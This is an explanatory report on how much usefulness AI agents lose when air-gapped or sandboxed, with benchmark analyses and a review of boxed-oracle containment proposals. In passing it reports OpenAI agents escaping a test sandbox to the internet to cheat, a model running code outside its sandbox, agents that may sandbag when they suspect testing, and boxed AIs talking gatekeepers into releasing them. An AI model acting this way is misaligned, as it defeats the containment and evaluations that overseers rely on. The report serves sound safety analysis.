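# The usefulness cost of physically isolating capable AI agents

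## What it means to isolate an AI agent, and what it can cost

An air gap is a physical separation between a computer, or a group of computers, and every outside network. No cable or wireless link joins the two sides, so data crosses only when a person carries it. Armed forces and nuclear plant operators have long protected sensitive machines this way, and anyone who runs a capable AI agent can do the same. An agent with no route to the internet cannot attack outside servers or send them confidential files, but it also cannot look anything up, download a missing program or file a form on a website. The usefulness cost of isolation is the value of the work an agent does when connected, minus the value of the work it does on the same tasks when isolated.

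An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or other programs. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent plans, acts, checks the result and adjusts, repeating the cycle until it finishes or needs a person. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published in April 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides an agent into four components: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment, which determines what files, websites and systems the agent can reach. In the paper's example, an agent submits receipts from a business trip by transcribing the photographs, sorting the expenses and entering them in the employer's system. When the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent asks whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive. Anthropic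 notes that without tools, Claude could read the receipt but not file it.

Even this modest office task uses stored documents and a live system outside the agent's own machine. A programming task usually involves reading some websites as well as downloading software packages, the ready-made components that most programs depend on, from public registries. The agent also needs a connection to its model, because in a typical cloud service the model runs in the developer's data centre while the agent's commands run on another machine. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds its tests in the same way. In AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the model runs outside the restricted environment and a control program sends its commands in.

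### Degrees of isolation

With open internet access, an agent can reach any address. Anthropic offers this as the "Full" setting in the cloud service for its programming agent, Claude Code (*Configure cloud environments*), and OpenAI offers an equivalent for its own, Codex. Neither company makes it the default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists the risks that explain why: the agent may obey a prompt injection (an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file), leak code or passwords, bring in malware, or use material with licence restrictions.

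A stricter operator allows access only to approved sites. Anthropic's default setting, "Trusted", lets a session reach package registries, cloud providers' toolkits and GitHub, a large code-hosting site. GitHub puts a firewall around its own agent, Copilot, with a recommended list of sites from which the agent can download what a program needs. OpenAI's ready-made list has about seventy domains, and a customer can also block the types of request normally used to send data. In Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company's engineers write that they now think of an approved list as a grant of capabilities rather than a filter on destinations, because an agent can use every function an approved site offers, including functions nobody had in mind when approving it.

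The next degree of isolation replaces the live internet with copies. A package mirror is an internal server that holds or fetches software packages for isolated machines to install, and a cached web is a set of stored web pages. OpenAI describes both in its technical report on a July 2026 incident in its research environment. Agents there got packages from an internal mirror, and some workloads could also read internet content through a cache. The company presents this as a balance of security and utility, since some of the work needed browsing or packages. A mirror that fetches packages on request needs an outside connection, but one that staff fill from a disk does not. OpenAI's redesigned cache can still fetch live pages for some workloads, case by case, so it falls somewhere between a store of copies and a filtered connection.

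An operator can go further and leave the agent connected only to its model. Anthropic's "None" setting comes close. It stops commands from reaching the internet directly, but it doesn't affect GitHub operations, which take a separate route, and the agent still communicates with the company's model service. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that this connection may let data leave the machine. AISI began an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, under similar restrictions, blocking all outside access except internal relays to language models. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent still worked out the institute's name, an employee's full name and a timeline of the institute's research.

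Removing the last connection between two systems creates an air gap. CISA (2020), the US cybersecurity agency, reproduces the official American definition in its glossary, under which the systems have no physical connection and data passes between them "only manually, under human control". TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)*, a trade reference, specifies that wireless links count as connections too. An air-gapped agent therefore can't rely on a model in a distant data centre. Somebody has to bring the model weights (the file of learned numbers that makes up the model) inside the gap, together with enough hardware to run them. The air gap can still surround a whole building of machines that communicate with one another, and staff can stock that building with a package mirror, a library of documentation and a frozen copy of part of the web.

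The strictest arrangement places the air-gapped machines in a shielded room whose walls block radio signals. The room is meant to counter covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication, such as a computer's heat or stray radio emissions. The agent can still do every task it could do with the air gap alone, but shielding adds construction costs for the operator and inconveniences staff.

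Most environments that AI developers call "isolated" are not air-gapped. They rely on logical isolation, in which software and network rules separate machines that remain physically connected. This usually takes the form of a sandbox, a restricted computing environment in which the agent's code runs. AISI grades sandboxes on the tools they allow the model, how well they protect the host machine and how tightly they control the network. A sandbox can be strict on all three and still run on a machine with a network cable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test sandbox and onto the public internet. They had started without direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that offered a path to it. Software and network rules failed in that case, but no air gap was in place, so the episode is not evidence about whether air gaps work.

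### What isolation takes away

Operators can recover some of the lost usefulness through staging, which means copying in ahead of time the software, documents and data that an isolated agent will need. Cloud services already do this on a small scale. OpenAI runs a customer's setup scripts with full internet access, then by default switches access off before Codex starts work. Anthropic saves a snapshot of the disk after setup and starts later sessions from it. OpenAI's default suggests that agents can still do much programming work offline after this setup, although the company gives safety as its reason and does not claim that little usefulness is lost.

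Isolation makes some tasks impossible. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent in training was given a spreadsheet to complete, but the material it needed was behind Google Drive links that it could not open. The company had not meant to set an impossible task. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach either. Staging could have solved both problems, because a person could have copied the files in. But copying files does not help an agent that has to enter a claim in a live expense system or answer code reviewers' comments as they arrive.

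Staged material also becomes outdated. Anthropic rebuilds its snapshots roughly every seven days. This is easy when a script does it over a network, but behind an air gap a person has to do each refresh. If refreshes are late, the software inside misses security fixes as well as new features.

Missing tools are harder to plan for. AISI notes that it is difficult to predict what a model will need during a long task. Anthropic's standard environment includes eight programming languages or language families, two databases and a handful of utilities, but it lacks Microsoft's .NET development kit. A setup script can add the kit, but the installation fails when network access is set to "None". A connected agent can often get a missing tool itself, whereas an isolated one must work without it or stop. Restricting access to files has a similar effect. In Anthropic's chat product, Claude runs code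 in a temporary container with no access to the user's own files. The company's engineers call the potential damage minimal, "but so is the ceiling on what Claude can do".

The model inside may also be older. According to Anthropic, a single generation can meaningfully change what agents can do, and an air-gapped site gets a new generation only after someone obtains and installs the weights. If the developer will not provide them, the site must use another model. Unlike a missing package, a weaker model lowers the quality of every task, including those that need nothing from outside.

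Manual transfer also takes up people's time. Someone has to choose the files, check them and carry them in, then inspect the results before they come out. The agent waits in the meantime, and one forgotten file can delay a run that would otherwise have finished in minutes. Isolation can also make supervision harder. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, entirely inside a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). Corporate security teams found that their monitoring programs could not monitor activity inside it, and Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards. Any failure during the virtual machine's start-up also left the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and kept only code execution inside. These problems arose under logical isolation, which engineers could change with a software update.

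Isolating an agent to test it limits what the tester can learn. Many of AISI's evaluations need outside services, for instance to find out how an agent responds to hostile material on the web. A bare environment can also lead the agent to suspect that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than in ordinary use, or even underperform on purpose. A clean result from a bare environment is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary use than it appears.

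Isolation can also save time, because an agent that can do less damage needs less watching, and that saving should be counted against these losses. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Users approved about 93% of the requests, and the more they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Anthropic then added a sandbox with the network off by default, and permission requests fell by 84%. That figure doesn't show how much time would still be saved behind an air gap, where staff also have to move files by hand.

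### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation has 100 tasks for an agent. Sixty, such as transcribing receipts already on the machine, need nothing from outside. Twenty-five need material that staff can load onto the machine in advance, such as the expense policy. Fifteen, such as submitting an expense claim, need live interaction. Suppose a connected agent completes all 100, and each of the 85 tasks that do not need live interaction is worth one unit.

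Let *q* be the share of the 25 for which staff staged the right material, and let *v* be the value of each live task. The connected agent produces 85 + 15*v* units. The isolated agent produces 60 + 25*q*. The usefulness cost is the difference:

25(1 − *q*) + 15*v*

Dividing this by 85 + 15*v* gives the cost as a share of everything the connected agent would have produced.

| Tasks staged successfully, of 25 | Live tasks worth 0.2 units each | Live tasks worth 1 unit each | Live tasks worth 5 units each |
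|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3% | 15% | 47% |
| 20 | 9% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 30% | 56% |
| 0 | 32% | 40% | 63% |

If all tasks are worth the same, perfect staging reduces the share of value lost from 40% to 15%. If the live tasks are worth five units each, the organisation loses nearly half the value even with perfect staging. The agent completes the same 85 tasks in both cases, so a test that only counts the tasks an isolated agent can finish will miss much of what an organisation would want to know before disconnecting it.

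The formula leaves out older models and staff time, which can matter as much as the staging. With 20 tasks staged and all tasks of equal value, the isolated agent produces 80 units. If it runs an older model that delivers nine-tenths of the value on each task, output drops to 72. If the transfers also use staff time worth five units, 67 remain, and the loss from isolation has risen from 20 units to 33. Six of those 13 extra units come from the 60 tasks that needed nothing from outside.

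The line between the 25 and the 15 is not fixed either. An isolated agent can fill in an expense claim and leave an employee to take it out of the isolated environment and submit it, which turns a live task into a staged one and adds a few minutes of human work. This works reasonably well when the task needs one exchange with the outside world. It works poorly when each step depends on the reply to the last, as in tracking down a fault in a remote system, because the employee then has to carry information in and out at every step.

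## What agents lose without search and live tools: test results

Most measurements of what an agent loses come from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score their models. On a few benchmarks, developers run the same model with and without tools such as web search. The difference between the scores is a first estimate of the loss, but it needs several corrections before it can show how much less useful an air gap makes an agent.

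### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that several developers now run both with and without search and other tools. Its 2,500 questions cover dozens of subjects, and some include images. The questions are meant to be difficult even for specialists and impossible to answer with a quick internet search.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks dated 1 September, gives scores with and without tools for the company's recent models. The tools let a model search the web, open pages and run code instead of relying only on its memory and reasoning. Fable 5.1 answered 60.9% of the questions correctly without tools and 65.0% with them.

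The table below adds older models from a June compilation by the trade publication R&D World (2026). It also adds one Chinese model, developed by DeepSeek, from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, which copies DeepSeek's published figures. The last column shows the loss divided by the score with tools.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Loss in points | Loss as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 6% |
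| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 11% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 29% |

Small differences between rows mean little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, yet R&D World's figures for Mythos 5, 59.0% and 64.5%, are about a point higher than Anthropic's September figures for Fable 5. That gap is about a quarter of Fable 5.1's total loss.

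The loss from removing tools shrank between April and September 2026 because Anthropic's strongest models improved at answering unaided. Their score without tools rose from 56.8% to 60.9%, while their score with tools hardly moved, from 64.7% to 65.0%. The test did not have a ceiling near 65%, since Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The comparison there includes no score without tools, so the loss may have grown again.

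DeepSeek's model is open-weight, so an operator could download it and install it behind an air gap without the developer's help. It also loses the most points without tools, about four times as many as Fable 5.1. One model is weak evidence, and DeepSeek does not specify which tools it used. Still, if weaker models generally depend more on looking things up, isolation will reduce performance most at sites that cannot get the strongest models. Fable 5.1 without tools scores slightly higher than DeepSeek's model with them, so on this test the choice of model can matter as much as the connection.

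#### Tools that would still work

Anthropic's tools include code execution, and an isolated agent can still run code. Let *N* be the score without tools, *C* the score with code execution only, and *T* the score with everything. Then

*T* − *N* = (*T* − *C*) + (*C* − *N*)

Isolation lowers the agent's score by *T* − *C*, but Anthropic published only *T* and *N*. If the ability to run code does not lower the score, *C* is at least as high as *N*, so Fable 5.1 loses at most 4.1 points from isolation on this test, and possibly close to zero.

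Code execution alone can produce gains of that size. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports that it raised scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 95% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 87% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Competition mathematics suits code unusually well because a program can check thousands of cases, so code execution is unlikely to add 13 points on questions about history or languages. But if a developer labelled those AIME results "with tools", readers would get the impression that isolation lowers Sonnet 4.5's score by 13 points. It would not lower the score at all, because an isolated model can still run code.

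#### Answers on the web, and answers in memory

Web access can also raise a score by exposing the answers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss the questions. It also has another model, Claude Opus 5, review every transcript, and marks an answer wrong if the review confirms that the agent took it from such a source. The company also limited the page-opening tool to addresses that had already appeared in search results or on pages the agent had opened, after finding in internal testing that a less restricted tool let a model run code outside the sandbox.

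Known cheating has had little effect on these scores. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered the with-tools score of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection flagged three more cases among the 2,500 questions. But reviewers can only correct for cheating they detect. Some of OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when they reached the internet from a closed environment to cheat on a test.

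Memorised answers have the opposite effect, because they raise the score without tools and make isolation look less harmful to usefulness than it is. This is hard to rule out even on ArXivMath, a benchmark that takes its problems from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 (Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards) scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them on the 49 problems for June 2026, a difference of little more than one problem. But the model's training data runs to June 2026, and Anthropic warns that it may include some of those abstracts. If the tools included web search, the connected agent could also have found the same abstracts online.

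### BrowseComp

BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, tests the kind of work that isolation should hinder most. Its 1,266 questions ask for hard-to-find facts and usually require the agent to connect evidence from several web pages. The answers are short and easy to check, but an agent may run dozens of searches before it finds the page it needs.

With web access, the best agents now get most of these right. In R&D World's June figures, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% working alone, and a team of agents using the same model scored 93.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 84.4%.

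According to *Section 6*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored 86.9% with search and 24.0% with no tools and no "thinking" (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). R&D World gives the score with search as 87.9%. The drop from 86.9% is 62.9 points, eight times the model's loss on Humanity's Last Exam.

Some of that drop comes from switching off thinking, which an isolated agent would keep. With thinking on, the model might have worked out or recalled more answers. But 24% is surprisingly high for questions that should require browsing, and the summary interprets it as a sign that some answers were in the training data. An isolated agent would probably do worse on new questions. The first problem makes the loss from isolation look too large and the second makes it look too small, and the published scores do not show which effect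 is larger.

BrowseComp is becoming less informative as scores approach 100%. In its September system card, Anthropic reports a different research test, DRACO, which the search company Perplexity built from real users' questions. Experts wrote the marking schemes for its 100 tasks, which cover accuracy, depth, presentation and citations. DRACO is closer to paid research than searching for one obscure fact is, but Anthropic ran it only with web search and code execution.

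### Replacing the web with stored documents

Staff can supply an isolated agent with documents, so it doesn't have to work from memory. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) resembles this arrangement. It is a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, averaging about 5,000 words each, instead of the live web.

To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and had it search the web for supporting pages. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages contained everything a person would need to reach the answer, and looking for more pages where they did not. To make the search difficult, the researchers also added distracting documents, which they collected by splitting each question into about seven simpler ones and saving the Google results for those.

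Conditions for staging were ideal because the people choosing the documents already knew the answers, unlike staff who stock a library for a real research project. Even so, the researchers had to drop 436 of the 1,266 questions, about a third. They dropped 124 because o3 produced no usable evidence, 137 because at least one page would not download, and 175 because they failed the human check, in some cases due to problems with the question itself.

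#### How much depends on the search method

Each agent got a search tool that returned the opening few hundred words of five documents. The researchers compared several methods of choosing those five. BM25, which long predates language models, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. Qwen3-Embed-8B is a language model that turns the query and every document into lists of numbers, then returns the documents whose lists are closest to the query's, so it can find a relevant page that uses different wording. Both methods can search a stored collection without the internet.

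| Agent's model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embed-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 36.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% | 33.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| SearchR1-32B | 3.9% | 10.4% |

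Every agent did better with the second method, and several more than doubled their scores. For the two weakest agents, the researchers also tried smaller versions of the same search model and a competing model, ReasonIR. Qwen3-32B scored 4.1% with the smallest version, 7.8% with the middle one and 9.2% with ReasonIR. SearchR1-32B scored 5.7%, 9.4% and 9.4% with the same three.

GPT-4.1's results show most clearly how much an agent with a staged library depends on search. The collection always contained the necessary pages, but the model scored only 14.6% with BM25 and 35.4% with the better search. It reached 43.6% when it could also open whole documents, and 93.5% when the researchers skipped the search and gave it all the documents that supported the answer. Staging therefore takes more than copying the right material across an air gap, since the agent still has to find it.

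Weaker models had more trouble searching than reading. Given the right documents, Qwen3-32B answered 83.3% of the questions, not far behind GPT-4.1. When it had to find the documents itself, it averaged fewer than one search per question, even though the instructions told it to use the search tool, while GPT-5 averaged more than twenty. An operator with only a modest model on an isolated system might get better results by having someone who knows which documents matter select them, though this takes staff time.

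More computing can also raise scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 13.4% at its lowest reasoning setting and 34.6% at its highest, as its searches rose from about two per question to about 24. Further training has done less for very small models. *CAFE* (2026), which studies search agents that learn from feedback on their own attempts, raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 7.7%. These scores are low even allowing for the study's marking, which requires an exact match with the reference answer and is stricter than the marking by Chen and colleagues.

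An operator may not need a search index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the BrowseComp-Plus documents directly with command-line tools. With this approach, staff would not have to rebuild an index whenever they carry in new material.

#### A larger library

Copying more of the web into an offline collection can lower an agent's scores. Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to about 9.8 million documents by adding a general set of educational web pages. (They call this a tenfold increase, but by their own counts it is nearly a hundredfold.) With the better search method, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% and SearchR1-32B's from 10.4% to 8.3%. With BM25, both scores rose slightly, from 3.5% to 5.4% and from 3.9% to 4.7%.

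The researchers tested the larger collection only with these two weak agents, and only on questions whose evidence was already in the smaller one, so the extra documents could do little except make that evidence harder to find. A real operator doesn't know which questions will come up, and a larger collection is more likely to contain the answer to an unexpected one. The result shows that adding documents can make agents perform worse, but it doesn't establish what size is best.

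These scores also don't measure what share of a connected agent's performance is possible with a stored collection, because Chen and colleagues compared search methods with each other and not with the live web. GPT-5's 70.1% is 582 of the 830 remaining questions. On the pessimistic assumption that an isolated agent would fail all 436 dropped questions, it would have answered 46% of the original 1,266. The agents date from August 2025, and newer models would probably search the same documents better.

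### Programming and desktop work offline

Programming should suffer less than research, because much of what a programmer needs can be stored on the machine. ProgramBench, a demanding test of this, gives the agent a compiled program and its documentation and asks it to write new source code that behaves the same way. The agent is not allowed to use the internet or tools that turn the program back into readable code. The 200 tasks range from small command-line utilities to SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video.

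Anthropic left out 34 tasks with unreliable tests and removed the usual six-hour limit. On the remaining 166 tasks, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. These figures are shares of tests passed, not of programs fully rebuilt. They show that a strong agent can do long, difficult programming work using only local material.

Despite these results, agents can still lose something by doing such work offline. All of these programs come from open-source projects, so a connected agent could download the original code. A test of skill has to forbid that, but an organisation that wanted a working copy of SQLite could use the free download. An isolated agent would have to reconstruct the program, which is slower and produces an imperfect copy.

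OSWorld tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores for an "offline set" of tasks from version 2.1, which presumably leaves out tasks that need a live website. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, Opus 5.5 87.2%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 81.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 79.5%. These scores include credit for partly finished tasks. On the earlier OSWorld 2.0, partial credit raised Fable 5.1's score from 41.7% to 77.9%. A form that is three-quarters complete may be of little use to someone who needs all of it, especially if the agent cannot fetch the missing entries.

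### From test scores to a usefulness cost

A direct measurement would test one agent with and without network access, keeping the tasks, code tools and thinking budget the same. None of the comparisons above does this. The Humanity's Last Exam comparison adds code execution along with web access, the BrowseComp comparison also changes the thinking budget, and the offline programming and desktop scores have no matching scores with network access.

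Even a perfect measurement on these questions would not settle the cost for an organisation, because the authors chose the questions for their relation to search. Phan and colleagues wanted questions that a quick search would not answer, while BrowseComp's authors wanted questions that need a great deal of searching. Claude Mythos Preview lost 7.9 points on one and 62.9 on the other. Suppose a share *w* of an organisation's tasks resembles BrowseComp and the rest resemble Humanity's Last Exam. The expected loss in points is then

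7.9(1 − *w*) + 62.9*w* = 7.9 + 55*w*

The loss is about 13 points if *w* is 10% and about 35 points if it is 50%. The size of the loss depends mostly on *w*, which the benchmarks don't measure. An organisation could estimate its own *w* by logging what its connected agents look up and checking how often the results changed the work.

Most office tasks are unlike those in either test. Both tests also leave out the live tasks that made up nearly half the value in one version of the earlier example.

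Accuracy also counts a wrong answer the same as a missing one, although a confident wrong answer can do more harm because someone may act on it. Chen and colleagues asked each agent to state how confident it was and compared that with its actual accuracy. For GPT-4.1 the error was 69 percentage points with BM25 and 55 with the better search. It answered only 14.6% of the questions correctly with BM25, so it was far too confident. Most of the other agents were also better calibrated with the better search, although o3 was slightly worse. A badly stocked or badly indexed library may therefore create checking work as well as reduce the number of correct answers, and the people doing the checking will need the outside access that the agent lacks.

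### Fewer interruptions in Claude Code

Sandboxing can also make an agent more useful. The 84% fall in permission requests mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's internal use of its Claude Code sandbox, described in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). This sandbox used logical isolation. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can use.

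At that rate, a user who once saw 100 requests would see 16. At the 93% approval rate given earlier, the user would probably have approved about 78 of the 84 that disappeared, which suggests that the sandbox mostly saved people from clicking "yes". This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different data and the sandbox may have removed an unusual mix of requests.

Some of that saving is possible without isolation. Anthropic has since built an "auto mode" for Claude Code that approves safer actions automatically, though the company warns that any such defence will sometimes miss a dangerous one. To be fair, an air-gapped agent should therefore be compared with a connected agent in auto mode, and the benefit of isolation is then smaller than 84% suggests.

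The figure also measures the number of requests rather than the time lost to them. Avoiding 84 requests saves less than three minutes if the user would have answered each in two seconds, but a single request that appears just after the user leaves for lunch may leave the agent idle for an hour.

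## Proposals for an AI that may only answer questions

An older proposal than the restrictions described so far is to seal an AI off and let it only answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, call such a system an Oracle AI and examine ways of controlling it. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposes a protocol for questioning one, which he hopes would delay any harm while people benefit from its intelligence. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, discuss a more immediate use for a container, in which developers could safely test an AI before using it.

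These proposals concern future systems as intelligent as people or far more intelligent. Operators of today's agents face a milder version of the same problem, because they have to decide what an isolated agent may send out.

### Useful output as a channel

The main objection to sealing an AI off is a short argument. A system is useful only if people act on its output. When they act on it, the system affects the world. Therefore no useful system is fully isolated. As Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, this holds even if the box itself is perfect, because an AI that can only answer questions might still trick or bribe the people who read the answers. An air gap doesn't prevent this, since a person carries the answer across it. (Physical covert channels, which bypass the answer altogether, are a separate problem.)

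The first premise holds if "act" includes forming a new belief, as someone does when reading a proof out of curiosity. Even a safety test whose only output is "passed" matters, because a developer uses the result to decide whether to release the system.

The second premise is true, but affecting the world through answers does not by itself make a system dangerous. A pocket calculator does this too, and it raises no concern because each sum has one correct result. The danger depends on how freely a system can choose its answers for their effect on people. It has a lot of freedom when a question is open-ended, and very little when the question has one correct answer that the reader can check.

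So the conclusion follows, but it shows only that a useful system is never completely isolated, not how large the opening has to be. An operator can try to shrink the opening by narrowing, checking or delaying the output.

### Answers from a fixed list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" can only pick from a list of permitted answers. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape, and that at least one message would lead people to release it. The oracle is safe as long as no such message is on the list. Nobody knows what the message would be, so for general answers they suggest estimating the shortest length at which a message could be dangerous and permitting only shorter ones. The most extreme version allows only yes or no answers.

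A single yes-or-no answer from an oracle can be very useful. Yampolskiy imagines a scientist with two potential cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, each of which would take three years to develop and test. If the scientist chooses by coin toss, finding the cure takes four and a half years on average, because testing the wrong one first adds three years. A correct answer from the oracle reduces this to three years. Yampolskiy considers the question safe because the scientist could have made the same choice unaided, so the oracle does no more than a very lucky guesser could.

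One objection is that few valuable questions have this form. In the example, the scientist has already found both candidates, which is probably most of the work. Another objection is that users might gradually relax the rules if an oracle has a good record. Babcock and colleagues accept that multiple-choice output can contain an AI, but they expect it to "severely hamper" the system's usefulness.

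Questions about the future have a further problem, because the answer can change what happens. If an oracle names the company whose shares will rise most next week, investors may buy those shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. They also suggest a way to judge answers that are hard to score. To find out whether an oracle is good at choosing research projects, a funder could fund both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then compare the two, though this requires a second grant.

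### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A choice among *N* answers carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so one choice among 1,024 answers carries at most 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A thousand such choices carry at most 10,000 bits.

| Output | Bits, at most | Equivalent in choices among 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 | 0.1 |
| One choice among 1,024 answers | 10 | 1 |
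| 1,000 such choices | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | 2,400 |
| A program of 1,000 lines, 40 characters each | 320,000 | 32,000 |

The last two rows count eight bits for each character, which is how computers commonly store plain English text. This overstates the information, since most strings of characters are neither English nor working code. If the page has 500 words, each from a vocabulary of 1,024, a lower estimate is 5,000 bits. By that measure, a thousand answers from the list carry as much information as two pages of text. An organisation that asked 50 questions a day would get a thousand answers in 20 days.

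Limiting the size of each answer doesn't limit the total information the operator receives, and answers that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an operator who trusts messages of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers (10 bits). The operator could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if the operator can verify the first half before running the second oracle. If only the complete answer can be verified, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle poses the same risk if its reward depends on several answers, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require that it maximize only the reward for its next answer.

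Low bandwidth protects well against the theft of large files. A one-gigabyte file contains eight billion bits, or 800 million answers from the list. At 50 answers a day, getting it out would take more than 40,000 years.

A limit on bits protects much less well against a short message that matters. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), Schroeder de Witt argues that such a limit need not limit harm, because a capable agent can use the little capacity it has for whatever does the most damage. One bit is enough to reveal whether a particular person has a particular diagnosis. The single bit in the cancer example is also valuable because a large decision depends on it, and a wrong answer would mean losing three years. Schroeder de Witt accepts that reducing capacity does reduce harm when the harm requires many bits.

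### Checking and delaying answers

An operator who wants more than ten bits at a time can check the output before anyone uses it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), from the theory of computation, that no procedure could determine for every possible program whether running it would harm people. But a reviewer doesn't need to judge every possible program and can reject whatever is too hard to verify, although this means losing some good work.

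The loss of usefulness varies with the subject. In mathematics it can be small, because software can check a fully formal proof line by line, however long the proof is. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) considers oracles that do only mathematical computation, and warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in them to manipulate the user. Programs are harder to check than proofs, because tests can show that a program does what its users asked for but rarely that it does nothing else. Free text usually can't be checked mechanically, so the operator depends on human review, as operators of classified networks often do.

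Delaying an answer does not change the number of bits it contains. Delay helps if a problem is likely to emerge during the wait, and the loss of usefulness again depends on the task. A proof is worth about as much after a month, but a prediction about next week's share prices would be worthless by then.

### Removing the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "counterfactual oracle", allows long answers and tries to remove the motive for misusing them. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone. An automatic scorer then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with no reward and people read its answer afterwards. If *F* is the quantity to predict and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward is

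*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to an honest forecast. Manipulating readers cannot increase the reward, because the oracle earns nothing when it has readers. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their simulation, a published forecast influenced investors and customers, making a company's profit 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

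This gap is an advantage for warnings, because someone who asks about future risks wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, so they can prevent it. However, nobody can use the answers that the original design hides. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users can read every real answer.

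The protection works only if the oracle actually pursues this reward and nobody, including the oracle, can tamper with the scorer. It also requires questions whose answers a machine can score later, which excludes most reports and designs.

### The AI-box experiments

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, tried to show that a person guarding a sealed AI could be talked into releasing it. He played the AI, and someone who doubted that this was possible played the gatekeeper. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper did not release him. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 in July, both let him out.

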